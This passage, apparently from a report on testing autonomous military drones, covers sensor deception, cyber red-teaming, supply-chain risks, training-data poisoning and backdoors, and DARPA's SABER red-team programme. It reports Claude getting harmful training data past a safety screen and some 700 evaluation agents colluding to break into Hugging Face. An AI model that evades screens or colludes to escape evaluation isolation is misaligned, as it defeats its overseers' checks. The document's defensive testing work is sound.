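Cross-checking had an error of zero against a patch on the camera image, whereas retraining the model on examples of such patches only reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.20. Cross-checking was much less effective against several false radar and identification contacts at once. Walter and colleagues suggest that extra contacts give the checks more information. That might explain why the results improved between three contacts and five, but not why the error rose from zero to 0.51. The error more likely rose because several false contacts can appear to confirm one another. Compressing the image worked better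 than cross-checking against small changes across the whole picture, with an error of 0.20, but it can also erase distant boats.

The system rejected false objects largely because the other sensors had not detected them. The same rule could lower its confidence in a real boat that produced no radar echo. A test that included only false objects would make the rule look better than it is.

Some cheap tricks defeat several kinds of sensor at once. A steel barn hides a tank from cameras, infrared sensors and radar. A recently abandoned tank has the same shape and radar echo as a crewed one, and perhaps a warm engine. The sensors are working properly in both cases, and adding more of the same kinds would not help.

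Reifschneider's disguised boats are a similar problem. Some coastal defences raise an alarm when radar tracks a boat that the camera has not detected. That check would expose a boat with an adversarial pattern on its hull, because the pattern hides the boat from the camera but not from the radar. But it would miss an explosive boat made from a real fishing boat, because the camera and the radar would both correctly detect a fishing boat.

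Reifschneider proposed comparing a boat's appearance with its movement. The software checks how fast the boat is approaching the site it might attack and compares this with normal traffic of the same type. Reifschneider tested this on recorded tracks of harmless boats, replacing the final part of each with a simulated attack. The check flagged 94 to 95 percent of supposed pleasure boats that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12 percent.

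An attacker who knows about the check can try to avoid it by approaching indirectly. When the simulated boat approached at 20 knots but 60 degrees off the direct line, the share of flagged attacks fell to 27 percent. If it then turned towards the site for the last nautical mile, the software usually flagged it, but typically with only half a minute of warning. The check makes the attacker take a longer route, which can be valuable, but it doesn't establish what the boat is.

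Together, the speed and approach checks also raised false alarms in 12.3 percent of encounters with harmless recreational boats. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to alert people, not to attack boats autonomously. The study used ships' broadcast positions instead of radar measurements and involved no field trials, so the rates in a real harbour could differ.

### Building the test matrix

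For a version of the imagined drone with an infrared camera and a small radar, the team could vary four things:

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera, infrared, radar, all three together |
| Range | 1,500 m, 500 m, 100 m |
| Weather | Clear, low sun, rain, fog |
| Deception | None, hidden target, decoy, blinded sensor, altered object |

That makes 240 combinations. Flying ten passes over a real tank and ten over ground without one for each combination would take 4,800 passes. The team can reduce this to 400 by recording from all the sensors on every pass and flying the drone through all three ranges, because only the 20 combinations of weather and deception then need separate flights.

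Recordings show what each sensor would have detected, but not how the drone would have flown if it had relied on that sensor alone, so the team should run some flights with one or more sensors switched off. As with jamming and spoofing, the team should also try deceptions in sequence, such as smoke against the camera followed by a warm decoy for the remaining sensors.

Each result needs at least two scores: how many real targets the drone missed, and how many times it attacked something else. An invented extract, with 40 passes over a real tank and 40 without one under each condition, shows why:

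| Condition | Real tanks missed | Attacks with no tank present | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, clear weather, no deception | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 94% |
| Camera, clear weather, hidden tank | 24 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 69% |
| Camera, clear weather, decoy | 6 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 69% |
| All sensors, clear weather, decoy | 9 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 81% |
| All sensors, fog, decoy | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 69% |

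Three of the conditions have the same overall accuracy. In one, the drone mostly fails to find tanks, and in another, it attacks something in nearly half of the passes where it should have attacked nothing. Near a village, a commander might accept missed tanks but not mistaken attacks.

One of Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests illustrates this problem. A large patch cut a detector's average precision, a measure that penalises false detections, from 0.71 to 0.02, but its recall, the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Someone who saw only the average precision might conclude that the patch hid vehicles, when it mainly caused the detector to report objects that were not there.

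The team should also break down attacks on false targets by what the drone hit, because attacking a plywood tank wastes a munition, while attacking an occupied lorry kills people. If the test range contains decoys but no ordinary traffic, the results will show no attacks on lorries, however dangerous the drone is. The team should therefore include civilian vehicles with dummies in them, both on passes with a real tank and on passes without one.

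## Testing software, training data and the supply chain

An enemy who can alter the drone's software does not need to fool its sensors with a decoy such as a plywood tank. The drone could do what the enemy wanted while its cameras and navigation receiver worked perfectly. Sensor tests would not detect a software change made after the tests were finished.

### Two stages of cyber testing

American operational testers look for such openings in two stages. In the cooperative stage, they work with the weapon's owners. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) described an overt search for all significant vulnerabilities through document reviews, physical inspection, interviews, automated scans and password tests. The owners of the imagined drone would give the testers diagrams and login details, so that they didn't spend time working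 out what a patient enemy would eventually learn.

In the adversarial stage, a red team acts as the enemy while an ordinary crew carries out a mission. The cooperative search might have found forty weaknesses. The red team finds out which of them can stop or redirect the drone, perhaps two minor ones in combination, and whether the crew notices and recovers. A programme that skipped the cooperative search would learn less, because a red team that has found one way in has little reason to look for others.

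DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which flies to a set point by GPS and then uses its own sensors to find its target. The Navy carried out the cooperative assessment in May 2025 and expected the adversarial one in the last three months of that year. The results will go into a classified report, so the public won't see them.

Both stages come late, when changes are expensive. The Department of War manual, in force since 25 February 2026, requires cyber testing during development to follow a "test-fix-test" cycle. Teams independent of the developer attack the system, the developer repairs it, and the teams check that the repair works and hasn't created a new vulnerability. They must also assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once. Attackers and defenders may share findings as they go, which is called purple teaming.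 Sharing helps them find and fix more problems in a short test, but the results are weaker evidence of whether defenders would have noticed the attack unaided. The manual therefore does not allow developmental tests to replace operational ones.

Autonomy complicates the adversarial stage because much of the result normally depends on people. The manual calls for representative operators, maintainers and network defenders, and testers judge whether they can detect an attack and recover from it. A drone out of radio contact has no such people aboard. The manual allows the "responsible entity" that receives a warning to be something other than a person, in which case testers have to find out what the drone's software does with the warning. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook warned that the operator's usual "sanity check" may be missing. The red team should therefore run its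 attacks twice, once with the crew's link working and once with it cut. With the link cut, the crew might never see an altered mission file that they could otherwise have caught.

### What the tests have found

The best-known public findings are now eight years old. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) attributed the Pentagon's difficulties partly to how computerised modern weapons are and partly to its late start in protecting them. From 2012 to 2017, testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development, according to OODA Loop's *GAO vulnerabilities plague entire generation of U.S. weapons systems* (2018). In one test, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. In another, the attackers used a basic technique that required little knowledge. Many owners and developers did not notice the break-ins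 and still believed their systems were secure.

In one of the better results, which Lygaas reported for CyberScoop, a weapon kept out remote users but not insiders. GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) pointed out that testers had not examined every system. The findings don't give a failure rate for weapons in service today, because developers could still repair the ones under test. They show that two people could compromise an expensive weapon in a day, which would rank such an attack among the cheapest.

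The results for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, are harder to interpret. DOT&E assessed 12 systems and judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The shortfalls came mainly from cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

The rise from 30 to 50 percent is weak evidence of progress. The systems differ from year to year, and if the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more out of 12 would pass about one time in eight. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and electronic attack, so the 50 percent pass rate is not for cyber tests alone.

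Some of the evidence also rests on incomplete testing. DOT&E considered testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and its list of limitations includes networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. There can be good reasons for this, such as the risk of crashing a server that other units need. But if the drone's mission-planning server is off-limits, the red team's failure to alter a mission file is very little evidence that the file is secure.

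The red team's skill matters as much as its freedom. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering fiscal 2019, described a widening gap between the abilities of Pentagon red teams and those of hostile states. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E still asked for more trained people, including specialists in AI and in systems that exchange data by radio. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2023, "relatively simple" cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical mission disruptions. Such attacks go beyond jamming because the signal carries data that the receiving computer processes.

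Staff cuts since May 2025 have also limited the "depth and breadth" of oversight by the office responsible for this work, according to a June 2026 GAO finding reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If reported vulnerabilities fall in the future, it might therefore be only because fewer people are looking for them.

### Commercial parts

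The imagined drone's computer, camera and radio would probably come from companies that also sell to civilians, and an attacker can alter such a part before the military receives it. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a presentation by a Pentagon cyber-testing official, uses a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the entry points of an invented system for managing emergency vehicles. The USB ports score 1 for the feasibility of an attack because the owners have disabled them and filled them with epoxy. Two vendors' supply routes score 5 for feasibility and 5 for the enemy's ability to use them, partly because test agencies have already demonstrated successful supply-chain attacks. Although the ratings are only illustrative, the contrast matters because sealing the USB ports does not protect against a computer that was compromised before delivery.

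The usual check starts with a bill of materials, a list of the hardware and software components in a product. Testers compare the list with databases of known flaws. This is inexpensive, and it catches cases in which a new weapon contains a flaw published years ago.

A flaw known only to the attacker will not be in the database. The DOD Cyber Crime Center's newsletter for defence contractors, *Myte Byte* (2026), gives an example in Cisco equipment that connects many contractors' sites, data centres and military installations. The flaw let attackers bypass the login. A sophisticated state-linked group had been exploiting it since 2023, but defenders did not identify it until 2026. For about three years, a contractor could have checked its equipment against every public list and missed the flaw. The newsletter does not link it to any altered weapon, but an intruder could also do a lot of harm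 by quietly copying designs. A threat model that assumed the enemy had never seen those designs would then be wrong.

The Department of War manual suggests another precaution called compromise hunting, in which experts search a system for malicious code and signs of earlier intrusions before cyber tests begin. Otherwise, testers might record an intruder's activity as part of the system's normal behaviour. Hunting works best when the intruder has left familiar traces, and it is weakest against altered chips. Examining a chip layer by layer destroys it, so the team has to assume that the chips it uses match the ones it examined.

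### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a drone's training data without access to the finished drone. Suppose a supplier of training images, or someone who has broken into its computers, adds pictures of tanks with a large orange square on the roof and labels them as lorries. Training rewards the model for matching the labels, so it learns that an orange square means "lorry". It still learns to recognise ordinary tanks from the other pictures. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and it appears only when the attacker supplies the trigger, in this case the orange square.

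An ordinary accuracy test measures performance on typical images, and typical tanks have no orange squares. In this invented case, the poisoned model looks as good as a sound one until someone tests the trigger:

| Test images | Number | Sound model correct | Poisoned model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Tanks with an orange square | 200 | 190 | 6 |

The main test would be unlikely to reveal the poisoning even if it happened to include a few triggers. If five of the 10,000 test images showed tanks with orange squares and the poisoned model got all five wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a larger difference between two equally good models.

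A planted weakness may also work better in the field than one the enemy has to discover. A planted trigger can be big and plain enough to stay visible from hundreds of metres because the model has been trained to respond to it, whereas the finely patterned roof decals blurred with distance. Tests with published adversarial patches would probably miss the trigger.

Inspecting the data offers limited protection. If 200 images in a set of 100,000 carry the trigger, an inspector who examines 500 at random will see one on average. The chance of seeing none is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37 percent. An inspector who finds one may mistake it for an ordinary labelling error, because datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain mislabelled lorries.

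*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. Perhaps the clean examples help the model learn when not to misbehave. The result suggests that a contractor that tests each supplier's batch separately could pass every batch and still build a poisoned model, and that adding more clean data is not a dependable remedy.

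Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) tested data screening in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Anthropic's Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave, and let Claude practise against a safety screen. After enough attempts, Claude got harmful data past the screen, mostly as fiction and role-play. The method may not carry over to a drone's recognition model, because photographs of tanks have no obvious equivalent of role-play, but practising against the screen would probably still help an attacker. A contractor should therefore be wary of letting a data supplier resubmit rejected batches indefinitely and telling it what was wrong each time.

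More useful checks begin with records of where each image came from and who labelled it. A team can then train a second model without one supplier's data and look for images on which the two models disagree. This requires another round of training for each supplier, and it works only if the team tests both models on something close to the trigger. If two suppliers copied their images from the same poisoned source, removing either supplier's data will leave the backdoor in place.

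### Model files and updates

Training produces a model file, which consists largely of millions of numbers. Nobody can tell from reading them that an orange square means "lorry", but testers can confirm that the file on the drone is the one they tested. They compare its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the approved version. A digital signature adds proof of who approved it.

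These checks catch a file that was swapped on its way to the squadron, but not one that was already poisoned when the testers approved it. A valid signature may even make people less suspicious of a poisoned file. An intruder in the software factory, the automated system that turns programmers' code into a finished product, can likewise insert malicious code before the product is signed. DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of software factories and supply chains, and under the Department of War manual, programmes should write access to contractors' facilities and test laboratories into their contracts. The manual lists delivery of source code, or the right to reverse-engineer the software, only "if applicable". A government that forgets to ask for either may later have to test software without being able to examine how it works.

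An update can invalidate the results of earlier tests. Updates are the normal way to repair flaws, but an attacker who compromises one could reach the entire fleet. Software patches are among the supply-chain targets in Standard's example. The manual requires developmental testers to evaluate the draft procedures for installing updates and for verifying afterwards that the system is configured correctly. It also lists changes that call for a new assessment of cyber risk, including regular software releases, new components, newly discovered vulnerabilities and new enemy methods.

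An old version of the drone's software may contain a flaw that a newer version fixed, yet still carry a valid signature. If the drone accepts anything with a valid signature, an attacker can reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw. An update test can easily miss this case, so the test team should try to install an earlier approved release as well as a forged one.

Frequent updates also overload testers. In its entry on the military's own cyber-warfare systems, DOT&E reported that the services' test agencies could not keep up with constantly changing software, and that the services "continue to field multiple capabilities with insufficient testing". An autonomous weapon that receives a new recognition model every few weeks would put the same strain on testers. Automated tests can repeat old attacks on every release, but they will not produce new ones.

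### Maintenance equipment and capture

The laptop that services the drone and the tablet that loads its mission may be easier to reach than the drone itself. A technician might plug the laptop into forty drones in a week, so one infection could spread through a squadron without any radio signal. Testers should attack this equipment as part of the weapon, in the hangar where people use it. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E's cyber programme sent teams on nine missions to test whether an intruder could get physical access to secure facilities. The teams found weaknesses at several facilities that would have enabled later cyberattacks.

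A break-in test reveals little about the threat from a disloyal technician, who has a pass and a good reason to be holding the laptop. The programme can require two people to approve a change and keep a log that neither can edit. The red team should then test these controls by playing a technician with a valid password. A real technician who knows which alarms the unit ignores will still have an advantage over most red teams.

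The enemy will eventually get hold of a drone and study it. Anti-tamper measures, such as encrypted storage that erases itself when someone opens the case, can delay this work. To measure the delay, testers can give specialists several drones, some intact and some wrecked, and record how long they take to extract the recognition model, the mission data and the cryptographic keys. The Department of War manual tells programmes to budget for test articles that the team can destroy or restore. Without them, testers will be reluctant to open up a drone.

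Time is the main limit on this test. If the specialists fail after three weeks, the programme has learned only that extraction takes them longer than that. A hostile state can spend two years on it, working on newly captured wrecks as it goes. The programme should therefore also examine what happens if the protection fails. A single capture may expose all 1,000 drones in a fleet if they share one secret key, but only the captured drone if each has its own.

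A recognition model is harder to keep separate, since every drone usually carries the same one. Replacing it after a capture may not help much if the new model is only slightly retrained, because adversarial patterns designed for one model can also work against similar models. The team can check this by building deceptions against the captured version and trying them on its replacement.

### AI and the cost of finding flaws

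The two-person team in GAO's report relied on a weakness simple enough to find in an hour. Subtler flaws have traditionally taken skilled people months to find, and the labour required protected many systems that had no better defence. AI now does some of that work. There is no public figure from 2026 for the cost of using AI to find a flaw in a weapon, but evidence from other systems suggests that attacks now require less labour.

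In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The target is as worrying for a weapons programme as the number of attackers, because developers often start from a model that somebody else has trained and shared, and an intruder on a sharing platform might be able to replace that model.

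RSA is a common method for digital signatures, which devices use to check that software updates are genuine. Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks, one of which bypasses older protections on signatures, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). A newly designed drone should not use 1024-bit keys, but military equipment stays in service for decades, and an old radio or maintenance laptop may still rely on them to verify updates. Testers who accepted "signed with RSA" as an answer a few years ago should go back and ask about the key length.

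The ranking of attacks by cost shows what cheaper discovery could do. Take the earlier invented example of an intelligence service that tries to sabotage a fleet of drones worth 30 million dollars in all. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt from 5 million dollars to 500,000, the same budget buys ten attempts:

| Invented case | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Chance that at least one works | Expected loss | Ratio |
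|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5 million | 1 | 10% | $3 million | 0.6 |
| With cheaper discovery | $500,000 | 10 | 65% | $19.5 million | 3.9 |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that finding the flaw was nearly the whole expense. The second assumption is often wrong, because the attacker also has to obtain the software, deliver the attack and avoid detection. A better model does not help with tasks such as getting a technician into a hangar. If discovery accounts for only a fifth of the 5 million dollars, making it free saves 1 million, and the service can still afford only one attempt.

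Defenders can use the same tools, and they have the source code, which they can search before the enemy has seen the drone. They can also eliminate some kinds of flaw, as DARPA tried to do on a helicopter with mathematically verified software. These advantages help little if repairs are slow to reach the fleet.

The test report should therefore list the red team's tools. DOT&E is working to give Pentagon red teams AI-enhanced tools, but its methods for testing AI systems themselves are still developing, and in fiscal 2025 it held three working groups to review them. If skilled people fail to break in after four weeks, that result becomes weaker evidence of security as AI models improve. The team should repeat the search when a markedly better model appears, even if the drone's code hasn't changed.

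### Whether the vendor is a threat

The company that built a model could alter it more easily than any spy could. This possibility is central to a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

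The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

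The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a government can punish a company for what it said even when the company has the power to alter its product. Neither ruling establishes that Anthropic ever tampered with a military system.

The government's concern is reasonable on engineering grounds. A vendor that trains a model can give it behaviour that no accuracy test will reveal, for the same reasons that apply to poisoned data. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can also change it or switch it off during a war. But this is true of every vendor. If being able to influence a model makes a supplier a risk, then a company that accepts all the Pentagon's terms is also a risk, and perhaps a less visible one, since a disgruntled employee or a foreign intelligence service could use the same access. Anthropic made its objections public, and a programme can plan around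 a use that its supplier openly refuses to support.

How much power the vendor keeps depends on how the military runs the model. If the drone uses a model running on the vendor's computers, the vendor can change it at any time. If the military holds its own copy and controls the signing key for updates, the vendor can influence the model after delivery only through what it gets into an update. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already prohibits suppliers from making unapproved changes.

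Testers can check whether a weapon works without its supplier and whether the supplier can alter it without the government's approval. For the first, they can cut every connection to the supplier and fly the mission. For the second, they can ask the supplier's engineers to install a change without the government's key, and compare the model's hash before and after. If the engineers succeed, the weapon should fail the test, whatever the supplier's politics or relations with the Pentagon.

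## Searching for attacks that nobody has listed

A larger test matrix would not have helped DARPA's detector. Its developers could have filmed Marines walking at dusk, in rain and through smoke, and repeated every run a hundred times, without ever including a cardboard box. Repeating tests gives a team more data on the conditions it chose but doesn't add new ones. Ranking attacks by cost doesn't add unlisted attacks either. Including a line for "other deceptions" in the plan doesn't help, because nobody can schedule a flight to test an unspecified attack.

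A team can schedule time to search for unlisted attacks, though. It sets a goal, such as making the drone hit the wrong vehicle, and lets people or software find their own way to reach it. The people may be a red team of specialists, or outsiders and ordinary soldiers. The software searches through simulated missions.

Specialists can search in the most depth, because they can use a stolen password to learn which pattern fools a camera, and change course when an attack fails. They are expensive, though, and tend to try the kinds of attack they already know, so a radio engineer will probably look for a radio attack. Software can find a combination of sun, smoke and speed that causes a failure and that no person would have tried, as long as its simulator includes all three.

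Soldiers bring ideas for attacks that are in neither the simulator nor the specialists' training. None of the Marines' tricks required knowledge of machine learning. A trial like theirs needs a goal, a prize, a few days, and permission to use whatever is lying around. It is unlikely to uncover a flaw in the drone's update procedure, but it is cheap enough to hold early, and its results can help with the other searches. For example, once somebody has thought of using a box, programmers can add boxes to the simulator and vary their size and speed.

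Such a trial differs from a normal user trial. DARPA tested four self-driving ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 and planned to collect soldiers' feedback in December, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026). Soldiers who work alongside a vehicle will learn whether it is useful. If they were offered a weekend's leave for sneaking past it, they would also learn how well it detects people who are trying to evade it.

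### DARPA's SABER programme

The most ambitious public attempt to build a free red team for military AI is also DARPA's. In March 2025, its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited bids for a 24-month programme to create a model red team that attacks the AI in military systems under realistic conditions. The programme is also meant to produce a toolkit and written methods that others can reuse. The intended users include DOT&E and US Cyber Command.

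SABER consists of two nine-month exercises. In the ground exercise, a self-driving vehicle crosses rough country and the red team tries to slow it down. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, heat sensors, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the air exercise, the red team tries to make a drone with rotors fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably carry only cameras and heat sensors. Both exercises concentrate on models that interpret sensor data, so they will provide little information about newer models that follow written instructions.

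The red team may combine physical tricks, attacks designed with knowledge of the AI, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. For example, DARPA allows the team to break into a system and copy its recognition model to improve another attack, such as a printed pattern. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy can also target the system's surroundings, sensors and data links, and the computers that train the model.

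Companies develop the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other research teams lend their existing vehicles and drones. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin's $4.7 million award is dated 1 February in BidPulsar's copy of the official notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

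DARPA had posted no results by early December 2026. If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground exercise should have started in June and finished three of its four experiments by the end of November, and the drone exercise would start in March 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests the schedule may have slipped. The public may not learn much even after the work ends, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

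### Whether anything existed before

DARPA justified SABER partly by claiming, with varying strength, that there was no established way to assess deployed military AI for such attacks. In January 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)* reported that there was "no known reported ecosystem" for doing so. On 12 March, the invitation for bids described the lack of a "well-developed capability". Bastian (2025), in the slide presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* from the same day, went further, claiming that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist". The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, makes a weaker claim, describing "a limited ability".

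Pentagon red teams had been attacking weapons' computers for years, including those of weapons with some autonomy. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends adversarial testing for autonomous systems, and its search tools include one for uncrewed vehicles that researchers described in 2017. The Marines' seventh day, which DARPA had arranged, was also a small, improvised red-team exercise against a military AI prototype.

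But a collection of tools and one good anecdote are not an established method. The guidebook covers adversarial testing in about two pages and mostly doesn't explain how to do it. No public source describes a standing team that regularly attacked the AI, radios and computers of deployed systems together in the field. A classified team may have existed, and the careful wording of January 2025 allows for that. An agency asking for bids also has a reason to make the gap it wants to fill sound as wide as possible.

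### How automated search works

Suppose the team wants to know whether the imagined drone could hit a civilian lorry while hunting a tank. The team first chooses what to vary, such as the height of the sun, the thickness of smoke, the distance between the two vehicles and the moment when GPS fails, and sets realistic limits for each variable. The simulator then runs a few hundred missions with values picked at random within those limits.

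Next, the software scores every mission. A score of "hit" or "no hit" would be of little help, because nearly all the early missions would end in "no hit" and the software could not tell which of them had come close. The distance between the lorry and the place where the drone struck is more informative. The software keeps the missions with the smallest distances, makes small changes to them, runs them again, and repeats the process. An invented search might go like this:

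| Round | Missions run | Worst mission found | Distance from lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 at random | Low sun | 85 m |
| 2 | 200 close to the worst of round 1 | Low sun, thin smoke | 40 m |
| 3 | 200 close to the worst of round 2 | The same, with GPS lost before the dive | 12 m |
| 4 | 200 close to the worst of round 3 | The same, with GPS lost two seconds earlier | 0 m |

Random variation would probably have missed this failure. If one mission in 10,000 ends with a strike on the lorry, 800 random missions have about an 8 percent chance of including such a strike. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a form of random variation called automatic domain randomisation, in which software changes the lighting, weather and terrain, as well as the drone's sensor noise and mechanical limits. This is a good way to find out whether a drone is fragile in general. It also covers parts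 of the test space that a guided search would abandon early because nothing there looked dangerous.

Guided search depends on scores that get gradually worse as it approaches a failure. The poisoned model in the earlier example may behave perfectly until the whole orange square is present. If so, the scores can't guide the search, and it does no better than chance. A search can also find one failure and then produce 500 slight variations of it. Testers should count those as one discovery and set the software to search for different failures.

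Detailed simulators are slow, so some researchers train a faster model to predict the score and run the full simulator only on the most promising missions. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) applies this idea to drones. The faster model will be least reliable on missions unlike those it was trained on, which are the ones the team most wants to find. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a tool that instead reproduces a real drone flight in simulation and then generates harder versions of it, so at least the starting point is something that happened.

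AI can also suggest what to test. The system in *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) proposes possible logic flaws in open-source drone autopilots, and a second component writes a test for each and runs it in a simulator. This goes further than varying the weather, because nobody has to list the flaws beforehand. In a random sample of 50 suspected flaws, the system produced a valid test for 36 at the first attempt and for 46 (92 percent) by the third. A test counted as valid if it ran and matched the suspected flaw, so the 92 percent doesn't show how many of the suspected flaws were real. It also doesn't show that a flaw would recur on a real drone, because the tests ran in a simulator.

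Of the four cases that failed, one was a lost connection and the other three were tests that did not meet their requirements. In some such cases, the system should have sent the autopilot malformed messages, as an enemy might, but it used the ordinary interface, which could not send them.

### From the simulator to real hardware

Some failures found in simulation could never happen in reality. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises this problem for self-driving cars, and it also applies to drones. For example, a simulated drone might crash only because a simulated tank accelerated like a motorcycle. The survey describes researchers who compared simulated, mixed and real tests and recommended using more than one simulator. A failure that appears in two simulators built by different people is less likely to come from a programming mistake in the simulator.

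Only tests on real hardware can settle whether a failure found in simulation also happens in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used automated simulation to choose test cases and then ran them with a real self-driving car at an industrial test site. They concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on the track, and that researchers can systematically measure and narrow the difference between the simulated and real worlds. This supports using simulation to choose tests, but it does not show that every simulated failure will recur. The study also tested a car on a track, with no enemy trying to deceive it.

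A sensible next step for the imagined drone would be to connect its actual computer to the simulator, which exposes delays and memory shortages that a simulated computer might not have. DOT&E has asked the Pentagon to invest in credible simulated ranges that can do this for autonomous systems. After these simulator tests, the team can fly the worst cases and some that appeared safe in simulation. Flying only the predicted failures will reveal the simulator's false alarms but none of the dangers it missed.

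Searching in a simulator cannot find attacks that use objects the simulator lacks. If its programmers never modelled boxes, a million missions will contain no boxes. The simulator's code therefore limits which attacks can be found, much as a list in the test plan would, but fewer people will notice what the code leaves out.

### Setting up a red team

The red team could start with only what a tank crew would know, then receive a captured drone, and finally get the design documents and the recognition model. The order matters because people can't forget what they have read. If the team succeeds with almost no knowledge, the programme has an urgent problem. Failure with full knowledge is stronger evidence of security than failure without it.

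SABER's original invitation ruled out handing over passwords or the model's internal numbers before an attack. But nineteen days later, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) promised experiments at several levels of access, including "white-box", which normally means full knowledge of the model. The later plan is better because testing at several levels shows how much the enemy gains from each stolen secret, and therefore which secrets are worth the most protection.

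**Time and money.** Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days, about as long as the Marines had, but the red team also has months between experiments to prepare. DARPA sets no limit on computing power but counts its use towards the cost of an attack, which is fair because a rich enemy can buy it. A weapons programme could give the red team several budgets to match the attackers in its threat model.

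The accounts should separate the cost of discovering an attack from the cost of copying it, which is often far lower. The budget should also include spare drones because, according to the guidebook, repeated hostile tests can wear out the system.

An independent judge, not the weapon's developer or the red team, should decide whether an attack worked. The judge should write the criteria before the first flight and have separate tracking data, as in the jamming tests. Otherwise the developer may dismiss a strange failure as a fault in the test, and the red team may count a brief change in a displayed label as a successful attack.

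A weakness of SABER is that the government team that carries out the attacks also designs and evaluates the exercises. DARPA states that the programme's main score most directly measures that team's performance. An outside judge would make the results more convincing, particularly in the drone exercise, where people may disagree about whether the attack caused a mission to fail. The team's overlapping roles don't mean that anyone will cheat, and a vehicle's average speed is hard to misreport.

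**When to stop.** The red team shouldn't stop at its first success, since the easiest attack may keep it from noticing several others. It could stop after a fixed amount of work, say four weeks, without finding a new kind of failure. A failure that could kill civilians is a reason to pause, repair the drone and start the four weeks again, because the repair may have made another attack possible.

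Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how much remains. If one finds 12 attacks, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is:

total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Between them, the two teams have found 18 attacks, which leaves about 12 still to find. If they had 8 in common, the estimated total would be 15, and they would have found 14. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all attacks are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of how many remain too low. The error would be worse if both teams came from the same training course, so one team should include people from outside the field.

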